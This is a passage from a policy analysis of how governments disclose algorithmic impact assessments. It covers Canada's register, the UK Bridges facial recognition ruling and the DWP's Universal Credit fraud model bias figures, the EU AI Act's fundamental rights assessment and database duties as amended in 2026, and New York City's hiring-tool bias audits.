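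Peljto and colleagues also review research from the Netherlands, which has had a national register since December 2022. Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The Canadian figure is similar, at 4 per cent, although the two studies counted different things. Dutch regulators and civil society groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use to them. However, filling them in had made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Registration may therefore improve an agency's behaviour a little even if no outsider reads the entries, as Selbst hoped impact assessments would.

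### What outsiders can do with a published assessment

One published Canadian assessment covers a model that sorts employment insurance files. The model identifies claims that a recalculation would not change, so that staff can prioritize active claims. The Government of Canada's 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to earn a deduction, but the system was still rated Level I without one, so it needed no peer review or notice to claimants.

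One safeguard is that officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file. But a claimant who has never heard of the model has no particular reason to ask, and at Level I the department did not have to mention it. A journalist or welfare lawyer could raise this weakness with the department, but probably would not have known about it without the published assessment. The Secretariat's 2024 draft would have extended the notice requirement to Level I.

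Outsiders can also redo the scoring. The questionnaire is open-source software, so anyone can enter a department's published answers, change one and see whether the level changes. This would reveal a system that only just qualified for lighter duties, but not whether the answers were true. A researcher would need test results or records of past decisions to check that, and the directive doesn't require departments to publish either.

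So far, the clearest uses of Canada's published material have been in research and policy. Academics have counted the missing assessments and criticised the register, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) has traced how the questionnaire and its scoring changed. It is much harder to find a case where a published assessment led a department to withdraw a system or helped someone overturn a decision. This may be partly because there are few assessments and no procedure for disputing one.

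## United Kingdom: assessments tested in court and released on request

Canada's directive gives courts no role in enforcing it, but judges in the United Kingdom have examined a police force's impact assessments and found one of them unlawful. UK campaigners have also used freedom of information law to obtain a welfare department's analysis of its fraud model. Neither case arose from a duty to publish, and UK organisations do not have to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Under a separate equality duty, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, and they often record how they have done so in an equality impact assessment.

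### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras on police vehicles or poles captured the faces of passers-by, and software called NeoFace Watch compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people it was not looking for.

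Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force could not check this but accepted his account. With support from the campaign group Liberty, Bridges asked the courts to rule that the force was acting unlawfully, but he lost in 2019. According to Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a barristers' commentary, the first court thought the force's data protection documents "just about passed muster".

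Bridges then won his appeal on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The Court of Appeal held that the law put too few limits on the force's use of facial recognition cameras, that its DPIA was deficient, and that it had not met its equality duty. The court rejected his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because the effect on each passer-by was negligible. It also declined to rule against a separate policy document, which the force had since revised to follow new guidance from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

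### How the force's own documents counted against it

In the DPIA, the force explained how the system worked, how long it kept each kind of data and whom it was looking for. It accepted that people might find facial recognition intrusive and that the right to privacy was relevant, then argued that its use of the cameras would be lawful, necessary and proportionate. It also said openly that it meant to process "as many individuals as possible". The judges therefore thought some of the criticisms from Bridges and the Information Commissioner were unjustified.

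The force's documents weakened its case more on the question of what stopped an officer from putting anyone on a watchlist or setting up the cameras anywhere. When the judges asked this, the force's barrister referred them to its impact assessments and operating procedure. An earlier privacy assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The Court of Appeal observed that the last category could cover anyone the police were interested in. The DPIA left that category out, so the force's documents were inconsistent about who could be on the list. On locations, the DPIA recorded only that the force had tried the cameras at all types of event, from concerts and sport to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use them next.

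The judges concluded that individual officers had too much discretion, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". They therefore also ruled against the DPIA, in which the force had assumed that it was respecting the right to privacy. Because that assumption was wrong, the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with them, as section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires.

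Bridges's success on this point did not depend on a wrong number or an overlooked harm in the DPIA. The Information Commissioner had complained that the force's DPIA ignored possible race and sex bias, but the judges treated that complaint as outside the ground of appeal. The ruling is therefore most useful against organisations whose legal basis is weak, and less useful to someone whose only objection is that an assessment is shallow.

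### A bias check that could not find bias

The court dealt with bias under the equality duty. In April 2017 the force completed an equality impact assessment that raised no concerns, and it never wrote another. Bridges had to show that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software discriminated, but he did not have to prove that it did.

The force relied partly on a police officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men, although two women with unusually generic faces accounted for many of the false matches. Almost all the false alerts involved white people. The officer saw no bias in these figures, but he had no information about the people who walked past without causing an alert. If very few Black people had passed the cameras, a small number of false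 alerts among them could still have meant a high error rate. The force couldn't supply the missing information because, to protect people's privacy, it deleted the data of anyone who did not match.

A manager at the software's supplier told the court that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal thought the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not allow a public authority to discharge its own duty. The force had never satisfied itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Having an officer check each match was also not enough, because people misidentify faces too.

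The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but it did not ban the cameras or write new rules. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, issued national guidance on watchlists and on where police may use live facial recognition. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023, to test their software for differences by race and sex. These steps addressed the main gaps the judges had identified, but they also made continued use of the technology easier to defend.

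Publication mattered less here than litigation. The police had advertised deployments on social media and put notices on their vans, so campaigners could find out about them. Bridges then needed Liberty's support, an expert witness on facial recognition and, above all, specific legal duties that judges could apply. The force would probably have had to produce its assessments in court even if it had kept them private.

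### The benefit-fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a system much like the fraud score in the earlier example. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment. Since 2021–22, a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk. DWP staff review high-scoring requests and decide whether to pay.

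For several years, outsiders had to rely on the department's assurances. The department told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, that it had carried out an equalities assessment of its trials, but it refused to publish the trial results because they might help fraudsters. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, made many freedom of information requests without getting details. Its *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that the first confirmation of the model came in July 2022 from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending.

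UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the auditors later described the human reviews and weekly fairness checks. But *DWP criticised for lack of transparency around automation and AI use* (Horton, 2024) reports the charity's complaint that the department's own annual report for 2023–24 still contained "no meaningful information" about which technologies it was testing or using.

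The charity eventually obtained an 11-page fairness analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained more analyses, including some of pilot tools, and Computer Weekly covered those too.

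The charity took its evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending. The committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The department published the analysis in July 2025.

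### What the published figures show

The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests for advances made in the year to March 2025. The department compared how often the model referred each group to staff, and how often staff then refused the advance, which it counted as a correct referral. In the table, a value of 1 means the group had the same rate as its comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative rate of referral | Relative rate of refusal after referral |
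|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were much less likely to be correct. The referral rate for people aged 66 and over was 49 times that of the 35 to 44 group, although they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and the department advises caution. Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to face a check, and staff refused them at about the same rate as UK nationals, so honest non-UK applicants also faced more than twice as many needless checks, relative to their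 numbers. The department admitted that for some groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

The department rated the results for couples as "good" because both their figures were below 1. That test is too generous, because a group can pass it and still face more needless checks. If staff refused 40 of every 100 referred requests from single people, they would have refused only about 10 of every 100 from couples. About 90 of every 100 couples' referrals would then have been needless, compared with 60 for single people. Even after allowing for their lower referral rate, couples would face about 25 per cent more needless checks than the same number of single applicants (0.83 × 90 ÷ 60). Outsiders can identify this weakness from the published assessment, but they can't measure its effect because the assessment omits the actual refusal rates.

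The harm from a needless check may be small, since the median delay was one day among requests that the model referred and staff approved. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a long delay matters to someone with no money for food. Staff receive some randomly chosen low-risk cases along with those the model refers, and are not told which are which.

The department could test only one characteristic protected by the Equality Act, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions for it to compare results by race, sex or disability. Its conclusion that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" therefore covers much less than it appears to. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes evidence from Amnesty International, which warned that the department might have created systems that are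 "untestable for discrimination".

The Bridges judgment gives this criticism some legal weight. The judges held that a public authority has a duty to acquire relevant equality information it lacks, and that human review does not fulfil the duty. The department could reply that it has investigated far more thoroughly than South Wales Police did, and that the law requires only reasonable steps.

### What happened after publication

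The department kept using the model. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Trendall reports that the department would not say whether this exceeded the tool's cost. In its fairness assessment, the department had credited the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud, but in the letter it attributed much more of the prevented fraud to its wider controls. This information matters a lot in judging whether the extra checks are worthwhile, and it came out because MPs were asking questions.

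The next outside review depended on information that the public can't see. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK after Brexit, looked into possible nationality discrimination. In August 2026 it decided to take no action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Officials had shown it classified material that assured it nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. That is useful evidence, but a model that doesn't use nationality can still produce a nationality gap if it uses other facts that differ between the groups. The IMA may have examined this possibility in private, but readers of its decision can't check whether it did.

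In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. This may be technically correct, since the advances model sends requests to staff who decide on payment, but readers who didn't already know about that model would not learn of it from the reply. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a different model, which would help choose existing claims for review.

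Freedom of information law gave outsiders figures that they could take to Parliament, and the department then published fuller ones. This took years of work by organisations with staff to challenge refusals. But without a court ruling or an order from a regulator, the department could decide for itself what to do about the disparities.

### The recording standard

The government also has a standard for publishing information before anyone asks, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which it introduced in 2021 and made mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A completed record describes what a tool does, how staff use it, what data it relies on and which impact assessments the department has made. The obligation comes from government guidance, so departments that ignore it are not breaking a law. Local councils can choose whether to use the standard, so the city in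 the earlier example would not have to file a record for its fraud score.

Departments mostly ignored the standard while it was voluntary. By April 2026, 125 records were online, and Trendall found that all but nine had appeared since the start of 2025. Twelve came from the DWP. The total doesn't show how many tools still lack a record. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, said the advances model showed why departments need to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

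The record for that model also shows that a department can file a record while disclosing little. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, the DWP withheld 17 fields, citing the crime-prevention exemption in freedom of information law. It also withheld the model's name and version number, which seem less likely to help a fraudster than details of its design or data. In the field for risks and mitigations, the department repeated its conclusion that there were minimal concerns and named no risks.

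Someone who is refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that the recording standard has no equivalent route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A reader could request the missing fields under the Act and challenge any refusal, but the standard was supposed to spare outsiders that work.

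### Private companies

Outsiders have far fewer ways to obtain an assessment from a private company. If a British bank used the fraud score on its customers, it would probably need a DPIA, but it would not have to publish it or file a transparency record. Freedom of information law covers public authorities, so a journalist could not use it to demand the bank's assessment. Customers can ask for the personal data a bank holds about them, but this right does not cover its analysis of how the system treats everyone else. The Information Commissioner can require a company to hand over a DPIA, and a court can order disclosure during a lawsuit.

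Even a leaked DPIA would be less useful to a customer suing the bank than the police documents were to Bridges. Two of his three successful grounds relied on the right to privacy in human rights law and on the equality duty, which mainly bind public bodies. A customer could still argue that the DPIA was inadequate under data protection law, or that the bank had discriminated. But a discrimination claim would require evidence that the score disadvantaged a protected group, whereas Bridges only had to show that the police had not looked hard enough for bias. The customer would need test results or records of past decisions, which the bank would hold.

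## EU AI Act: what public and private deployers must disclose

A bank in the European Union that uses AI to score borrowers will have to assess the effects on their fundamental rights and report the results to a regulator, but it won't have to publish them. A city that uses AI to score welfare claims will have to publish a summary of its assessment. A shop that uses AI to screen job applicants won't have to write an assessment.

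These differences come from two duties in the EU AI Act that apply to different groups of deployers. Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and Article 49 requires some to register in an EU database. The Act became law in August 2024, but most of its rules on high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended and postponed these rules in July 2026.

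### Who writes a FRIA, and what it contains

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit, welfare, policing and border control. *Article 27* requires public bodies and private firms that provide public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a system on that list, unless the system helps to run critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Other private deployers need a FRIA only for systems that score people's creditworthiness, or that assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance.

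A FRIA has six required elements. For the fraud score in the earlier example, the city would describe how its welfare department uses the score to choose 800 households for investigation, and how long and how often it plans to use the software. It would identify the groups likely to be affected, such as people with irregular earnings, and the specific harms they risk, taking into account what the software firm has disclosed about the system. It would also describe the human oversight, which here means the caseworker who reads each file. Finally, it would set out what it will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

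This list omits some important questions. The city does not have to compare the score with random checks or tip-offs, explain why 600 needless investigations a year would be acceptable, or consult claimants. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory assessment method, points out that the Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders, but Article 27 does not require it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

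In similar cases, deployers may also rely on a previous FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider, but they must update the information when they consider that something has changed. If the software firm sells its fraud score to fifty cities, it could supply most of the text for all of them. That would save a lot of effort, and a small city might get a better account of the software than it could write itself. But the firm doesn't know how long this city's appeals take or whether its caseworkers read the files.

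### What reaches the regulator

The deployer sends the assessment results and a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority. For a bank, this is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or even reply before the system goes into use. Deployers may not have to notify the authority if it has already authorised the system for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

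How much the authority learns will depend largely on the questionnaire. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, has to write it. No template existed in April 2026, according to *Proposing PaFRIA*, and the July amendment still lists it as something the office "shall develop". The authority would learn very little from a form made up mostly of yes-or-no questions.

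The delay matters because few deployers have done this before. In December 2025 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published a report on assessing high-risk AI. According to a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025), the report found that many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Deployers without that knowledge will probably just follow the form's prompts. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes an optional guide by two human rights organisations, meant to make the FRIA more than a formality.

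The 2026 amendment also allows a deployer to copy the relevant parts of its DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them. Under the old wording, the FRIA had to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same requirements.

This could save the city from describing its safeguards twice. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by nine rights organisations including the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) and Amnesty International, accepts that cross-references are reasonable where the DPIA really covers the same issue. The groups worry that deployers will say the DPIA covers everything and skip the rest. They write that most organisations focus on data security in their DPIAs, while some harms come from the automation itself or from data that isn't personal.

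A deployer that did this would be taking a legal risk, because all six elements still apply, but someone would have to notice. If a questionnaire refers to "section 4 of our DPIA" and the DPIA isn't attached, the authority would have to request the document to find out whether section 4 contains anything useful. The AI Office could largely prevent this by requiring deployers to attach or quote the passages they rely on.

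### Who else can ask for the assessment

Article 77 of the Act also lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain a FRIA that the public can't see. An equality body that suspected that a bank's credit scoring disadvantaged women could ask the market surveillance authority for the bank's FRIA, if it needed the document for its work. If the authority did not have the relevant information, it would have to get it from the bank without undue delay.

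The amendment made the market surveillance authority the point of contact for these requests, and EDRi lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened or complicated. Sending requests through another office could slow investigations, but according to the amendment's preamble, equality bodies and similar authorities keep any powers they already have to demand information directly from companies.

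Journalists, researchers and campaign groups have no equivalent right. They can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but they would need to know what a bank's FRIA contains to make a convincing complaint about it. They could try requesting the document from the authority, a public body, under national freedom of information law, though the bank would probably argue that it was commercially confidential.

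Member States must set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the Act. A weak fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may therefore have different consequences in different countries.

### What goes into the public database

*Article 71* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to set up and maintain a database of high-risk systems that is public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Providers enter their systems, and deployers that are public authorities, or act on behalf of one, enter their use of those systems. *Annex VIII* lists the fields for each.

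The city's own entry would have five fields: contact details for the city, contact details for the person who submitted the entry, a link to the provider's entry for the software, a summary of the FRIA's findings, and, if the city had to do a DPIA, a summary of that.

Annex VIII does not set a minimum length for the summaries or require any figures. The city could write that its assessment "found a moderate risk of unjustified investigations, which caseworker review reduces", and the public would not learn about the 600 innocent households.

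The provider's entry may be more useful to researchers. The software firm has to describe the system's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, list the countries where it is available, and upload the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these instructions must give the system's expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. If the city released its results, a researcher could compare the accuracy the firm states with what happened to claimants there.

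If reporters found a fault in one city's fraud score, they could also use the link between the two entries to look for every other public authority that had registered the same software. In the UK, campaigners had to send separate requests to find out which systems the welfare department was using.

### Five deployers compared

The table shows what each deployer would have to disclose once all the duties apply, assuming each has bought a high-risk system from another company.

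| Deployer | FRIA? | What the regulator receives from the deployer | What the public can see from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City scoring welfare claims | Yes | FRIA results and completed questionnaire | Database entry with summaries of the FRIA and any DPIA |
| Private firm providing a public service | Yes | FRIA results and completed questionnaire | The same kind of entry if the firm acts on behalf of a public authority; otherwise nothing |
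| Bank scoring credit | Yes | FRIA results and completed questionnaire | Nothing |
| Retailer screening job applicants | No | Nothing as a matter of course | Nothing |
| Border agency assessing travellers | Yes | FRIA results and completed questionnaire, plus a restricted database entry without a FRIA summary | Nothing |

Whether a private firm must register depends on the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, which requires registration by public authorities "or persons acting on their behalf". A company that allocates social housing under a contract with the city would probably have to register. A private clinic that treats its own patients may be providing a public service, and so need a FRIA, without acting for any authority. Article 49 doesn't define who counts as acting on an authority's behalf. The distinction matters a lot in countries that have contracted out much of their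 welfare system, because it determines whether residents can find the assessment summary.

The bank has to do nearly all the same work as the city, but it reports the results only to the regulator. Customers could look up the scoring software in the EU database, but the provider's entry would not name the banks that use it. If the bank had built its own credit model, it would also be a provider and would have to register the model, so the public would at least know the model existed. The bank would still not have to publish any part of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

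The Act doesn't require the retailer to complete a FRIA or register as a deployer, although hiring is on the list of high-risk uses. The retailer must tell job applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. This notice helps an individual who wants to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't show how the system treats applicants as a group, which the retailer may never have examined. Data protection law would probably require a DPIA, which the retailer could keep private.

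The border agency discloses less to the public than any other public body in the table. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure part of the database, and access is "strictly limited" to the Commission and market surveillance authorities, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Even there, the agency fills in only its contact details, those of the person submitting the entry, and the link to the provider's entry. The provider leaves out its description of the data and operating logic. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that police and border systems can omit.

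A border officer's decision can be as serious for a traveller as a stopped payment is for a family on benefits. There are good reasons to keep some details from people who want to evade checks, but the Act withholds much more. The public can't see that a system exists, which rights the agency considered or how a traveller can complain, though none of this would obviously help a smuggler. Canada's entry for its border tool Fuzzy Search had little on rights or complaints, but Canadians can at least read that the tool exists. Someone like Edward Bridges, who challenged the police in Cardiff, could not use the register to find out that an EU force was using facial recognition.

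### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

All these duties apply only if the system is high-risk, and its provider can sometimes decide that it isn't. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

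The fraud score could not qualify, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A harder case is software that summarises a claimant's file before a caseworker decides on the claim. The provider might reasonably call this preparatory work. But if the summary leaves out a medical condition and the caseworker doesn't open the full file, the summary has in effect determined the outcome.

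Deployers need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a database entry only for high-risk systems. If a provider decides that its summarising software is not high-risk, no city that buys it needs either. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system and give them to a national authority on request.

The Act originally required these providers to register their exempted systems in the public database and fill in nine fields of information. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed amendments to simplify the Act, including one that would have ended this registration requirement. *A view from Brussels*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole.

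EDRi points out that an authority's right to request a provider's reasons is of little use if the authority doesn't know the provider has exempted itself. This seems decisive, because without a list of exempted systems, an authority would have to find each one by chance or through a complaint, and the people affected would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

The European Parliament and the member governments rejected that part of the proposal. Under their May 2026 deal, providers would "again be required to register" these systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes this as a reversal of earlier drafts, though providers would have to submit less information.

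The final amendment dropped two of the nine fields: the summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so EDRi slightly overstates the change when it says that the provider's reasons have gone from the public entry. The entry for the software that summarises files would show that the provider regards it as preparatory work, but not why the provider thinks the summaries won't sway a caseworker. A welfare lawyer in Portugal could not tell from the entry whether anyone had sold the software there.

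EU legislators describe registration in the preamble as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but argue that fewer fields would reduce costs and be more proportionate. The saving is probably very small, because providers have to write down their reasons anyway and summarizing them in a few sentences takes little extra work. Keeping the list of countries up to date might take more effort, but companies normally know where they sell their products. Without these fields, a researcher or national regulator could need days to find either piece of information.

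The amendment also left a drafting error that shows how quickly the EU made these changes. Article 49 still requires providers of exempted police and border systems to fill in point 9 (the list of countries), even though that point no longer exists.

How often providers use the exemption will depend partly on official guidance. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. It then released a draft with examples and took comments until 23 June, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Clear examples would help outsiders question doubtful exemptions, but only for systems they had found in the database.

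### When the duties begin

The FRIA duty applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act originally provided. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Many systems already in use will have longer to comply, or may never have to. If a system was on the market before the starting date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city that bought its fraud-scoring system in 2026 could therefore use it for about four years before it had to complete a FRIA.

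Private deployers have no such final date. According to the amendment's preamble, a system's treatment depends on when the first unit of its type and model reached the market, and later copies are treated the same way if the design is unchanged. So if a company starts selling a credit-scoring product in October 2027, a bank that buys an unchanged copy in 2029 would apparently not need a FRIA. EDRi warns that this encourages providers to release systems before the deadline. The incentive may be weaker for credit models, which lenders have to adjust as the economy changes, but neither the amended article nor its preamble specifies how large a change must be to count as significant.

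The start date for registration is unclear. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 27. The registration duty in Article 49 is in the fifth section and kept its original date, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists it as formally applicable since 2 August 2026.

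In practice, there was nowhere to register. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission did not expect to set up the database until the second half of 2027, though it had a test version online by August. The rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that it has nothing to register yet. Cities also can't summarise assessments that they don't have to write for another year. The registration duty is unlikely to have much effect before the rest of the chapter applies, but the EU could have avoided the doubt by postponing Article 49 as well.

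The EU's database of high-risk AI systems should give the public a fairly full picture of the high-risk systems on sale and of the public authorities that use them, apart from the police and border agencies. It won't show which banks, insurers or employers use them. The European Commission's test page, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, therefore overstates what the public will get when it describes "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

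### Was the delay justified?

The amendment gives practical reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers need to show compliance, and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the preamble, this made the burden heavier than expected, and keeping the August 2026 date could have raised costs significantly.

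This argument is much stronger for providers than for deployers. A software firm that builds a system before the standards are final may have to rebuild it. A city needs no technical standard to work out how many innocent households it will investigate or how they can appeal. The city benefits from the provider's information about the system, which the postponed rules would also have required, and from knowing which authority to notify. But it could have made a reasonable start with the six elements in Article 27, and the Commission itself was responsible for the missing questionnaire.

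EDRi argues that the EU should have dealt with the problem by publishing guidance on time and giving the authorities enough resources. It also points out that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and did not produce a robust impact assessment of the changes. The Act itself requires some deployers to carry out impact assessments.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Act from the opposite direction, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. EDRi and Raposo want very different changes to the Act, but neither thinks postponing the rules solved the underlying problem. Whether the extra months help will depend on what the Commission finishes before December 2027, especially the questionnaire and the guidelines.

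### Why public bodies have to disclose more

The Act's preamble partly explains who must write a FRIA. Private firms that provide services such as education, healthcare or housing must write one, as public bodies do, because they carry out tasks in the public interest. Credit scoring is covered because a score can determine whether someone gets a home, electricity or a phone contract. Private employers don't need a FRIA for hiring systems, even though the preamble says these systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods, and it is hard to see what principle would exempt them when life insurance is covered.

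The recital on registration, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that public authorities should register and that other deployers "should be entitled to do so voluntarily", but does not explain why the two are treated differently.

There are sensible arguments for requiring public deployers to disclose more than private ones. Public authorities spend public money and have legal powers over people who can't go elsewhere, whereas a borrower can usually try another bank. Companies also have stronger claims to commercial secrecy and, as Selbst noted, may be franker in a confidential filing. Article 27 does not require regulators to publish anything about the fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) they receive, but a financial supervisor with FRIAs from thirty banks could report how many had compared their error rates between men and women.

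The argument from choice is weaker in practice because borrowers can't avoid a bad credit model if several banks buy it from the same provider, and job applicants usually don't know which software an employer uses until they apply. Commercial secrecy is also a better reason to withhold the full FRIA than to withhold a summary. A bank could disclose that it tested its score for age bias, and what it did about the result, without helping a competitor copy the model.

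Voluntary registration is unlikely to fill the gap. Article 71 provides for entries only by deployers that are public authorities or act for one, so it isn't clear where a bank that wanted to register would put its summary. British government departments mostly ignored their own recording standard until it became mandatory, even though they had less to lose commercially than a bank.

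## New York City: employers must post bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. A retailer that screens job applicants with AI in the city might have to post figures on its website showing how the software treats them by sex and race, while a European retailer won't have to publish anything about how its software treats applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

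### Which tools count, and what employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates, if employers use the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rule of April 2023. The law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

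The law applies if a New York retailer gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 30 per cent to work experience and 30 per cent to an interview. If the retailer instead gives the score 30 per cent and the interview 40 per cent, the law probably doesn't apply, although the software is the same and its score could still determine whether an applicant gets the job.

One of the three main duties of an employer using a tool covered by the law is to make sure that an independent auditor has tested it in the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build the tool. But the employer or vendor normally hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Economists have studied this conflict in an experiment with polluting factories. The city does not approve or license auditors.

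The employer must also post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the number of applicants in each group, how often each group advanced, where the data came from, how many people's sex or race was unknown, and when the employer started using the tool.

Finally, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

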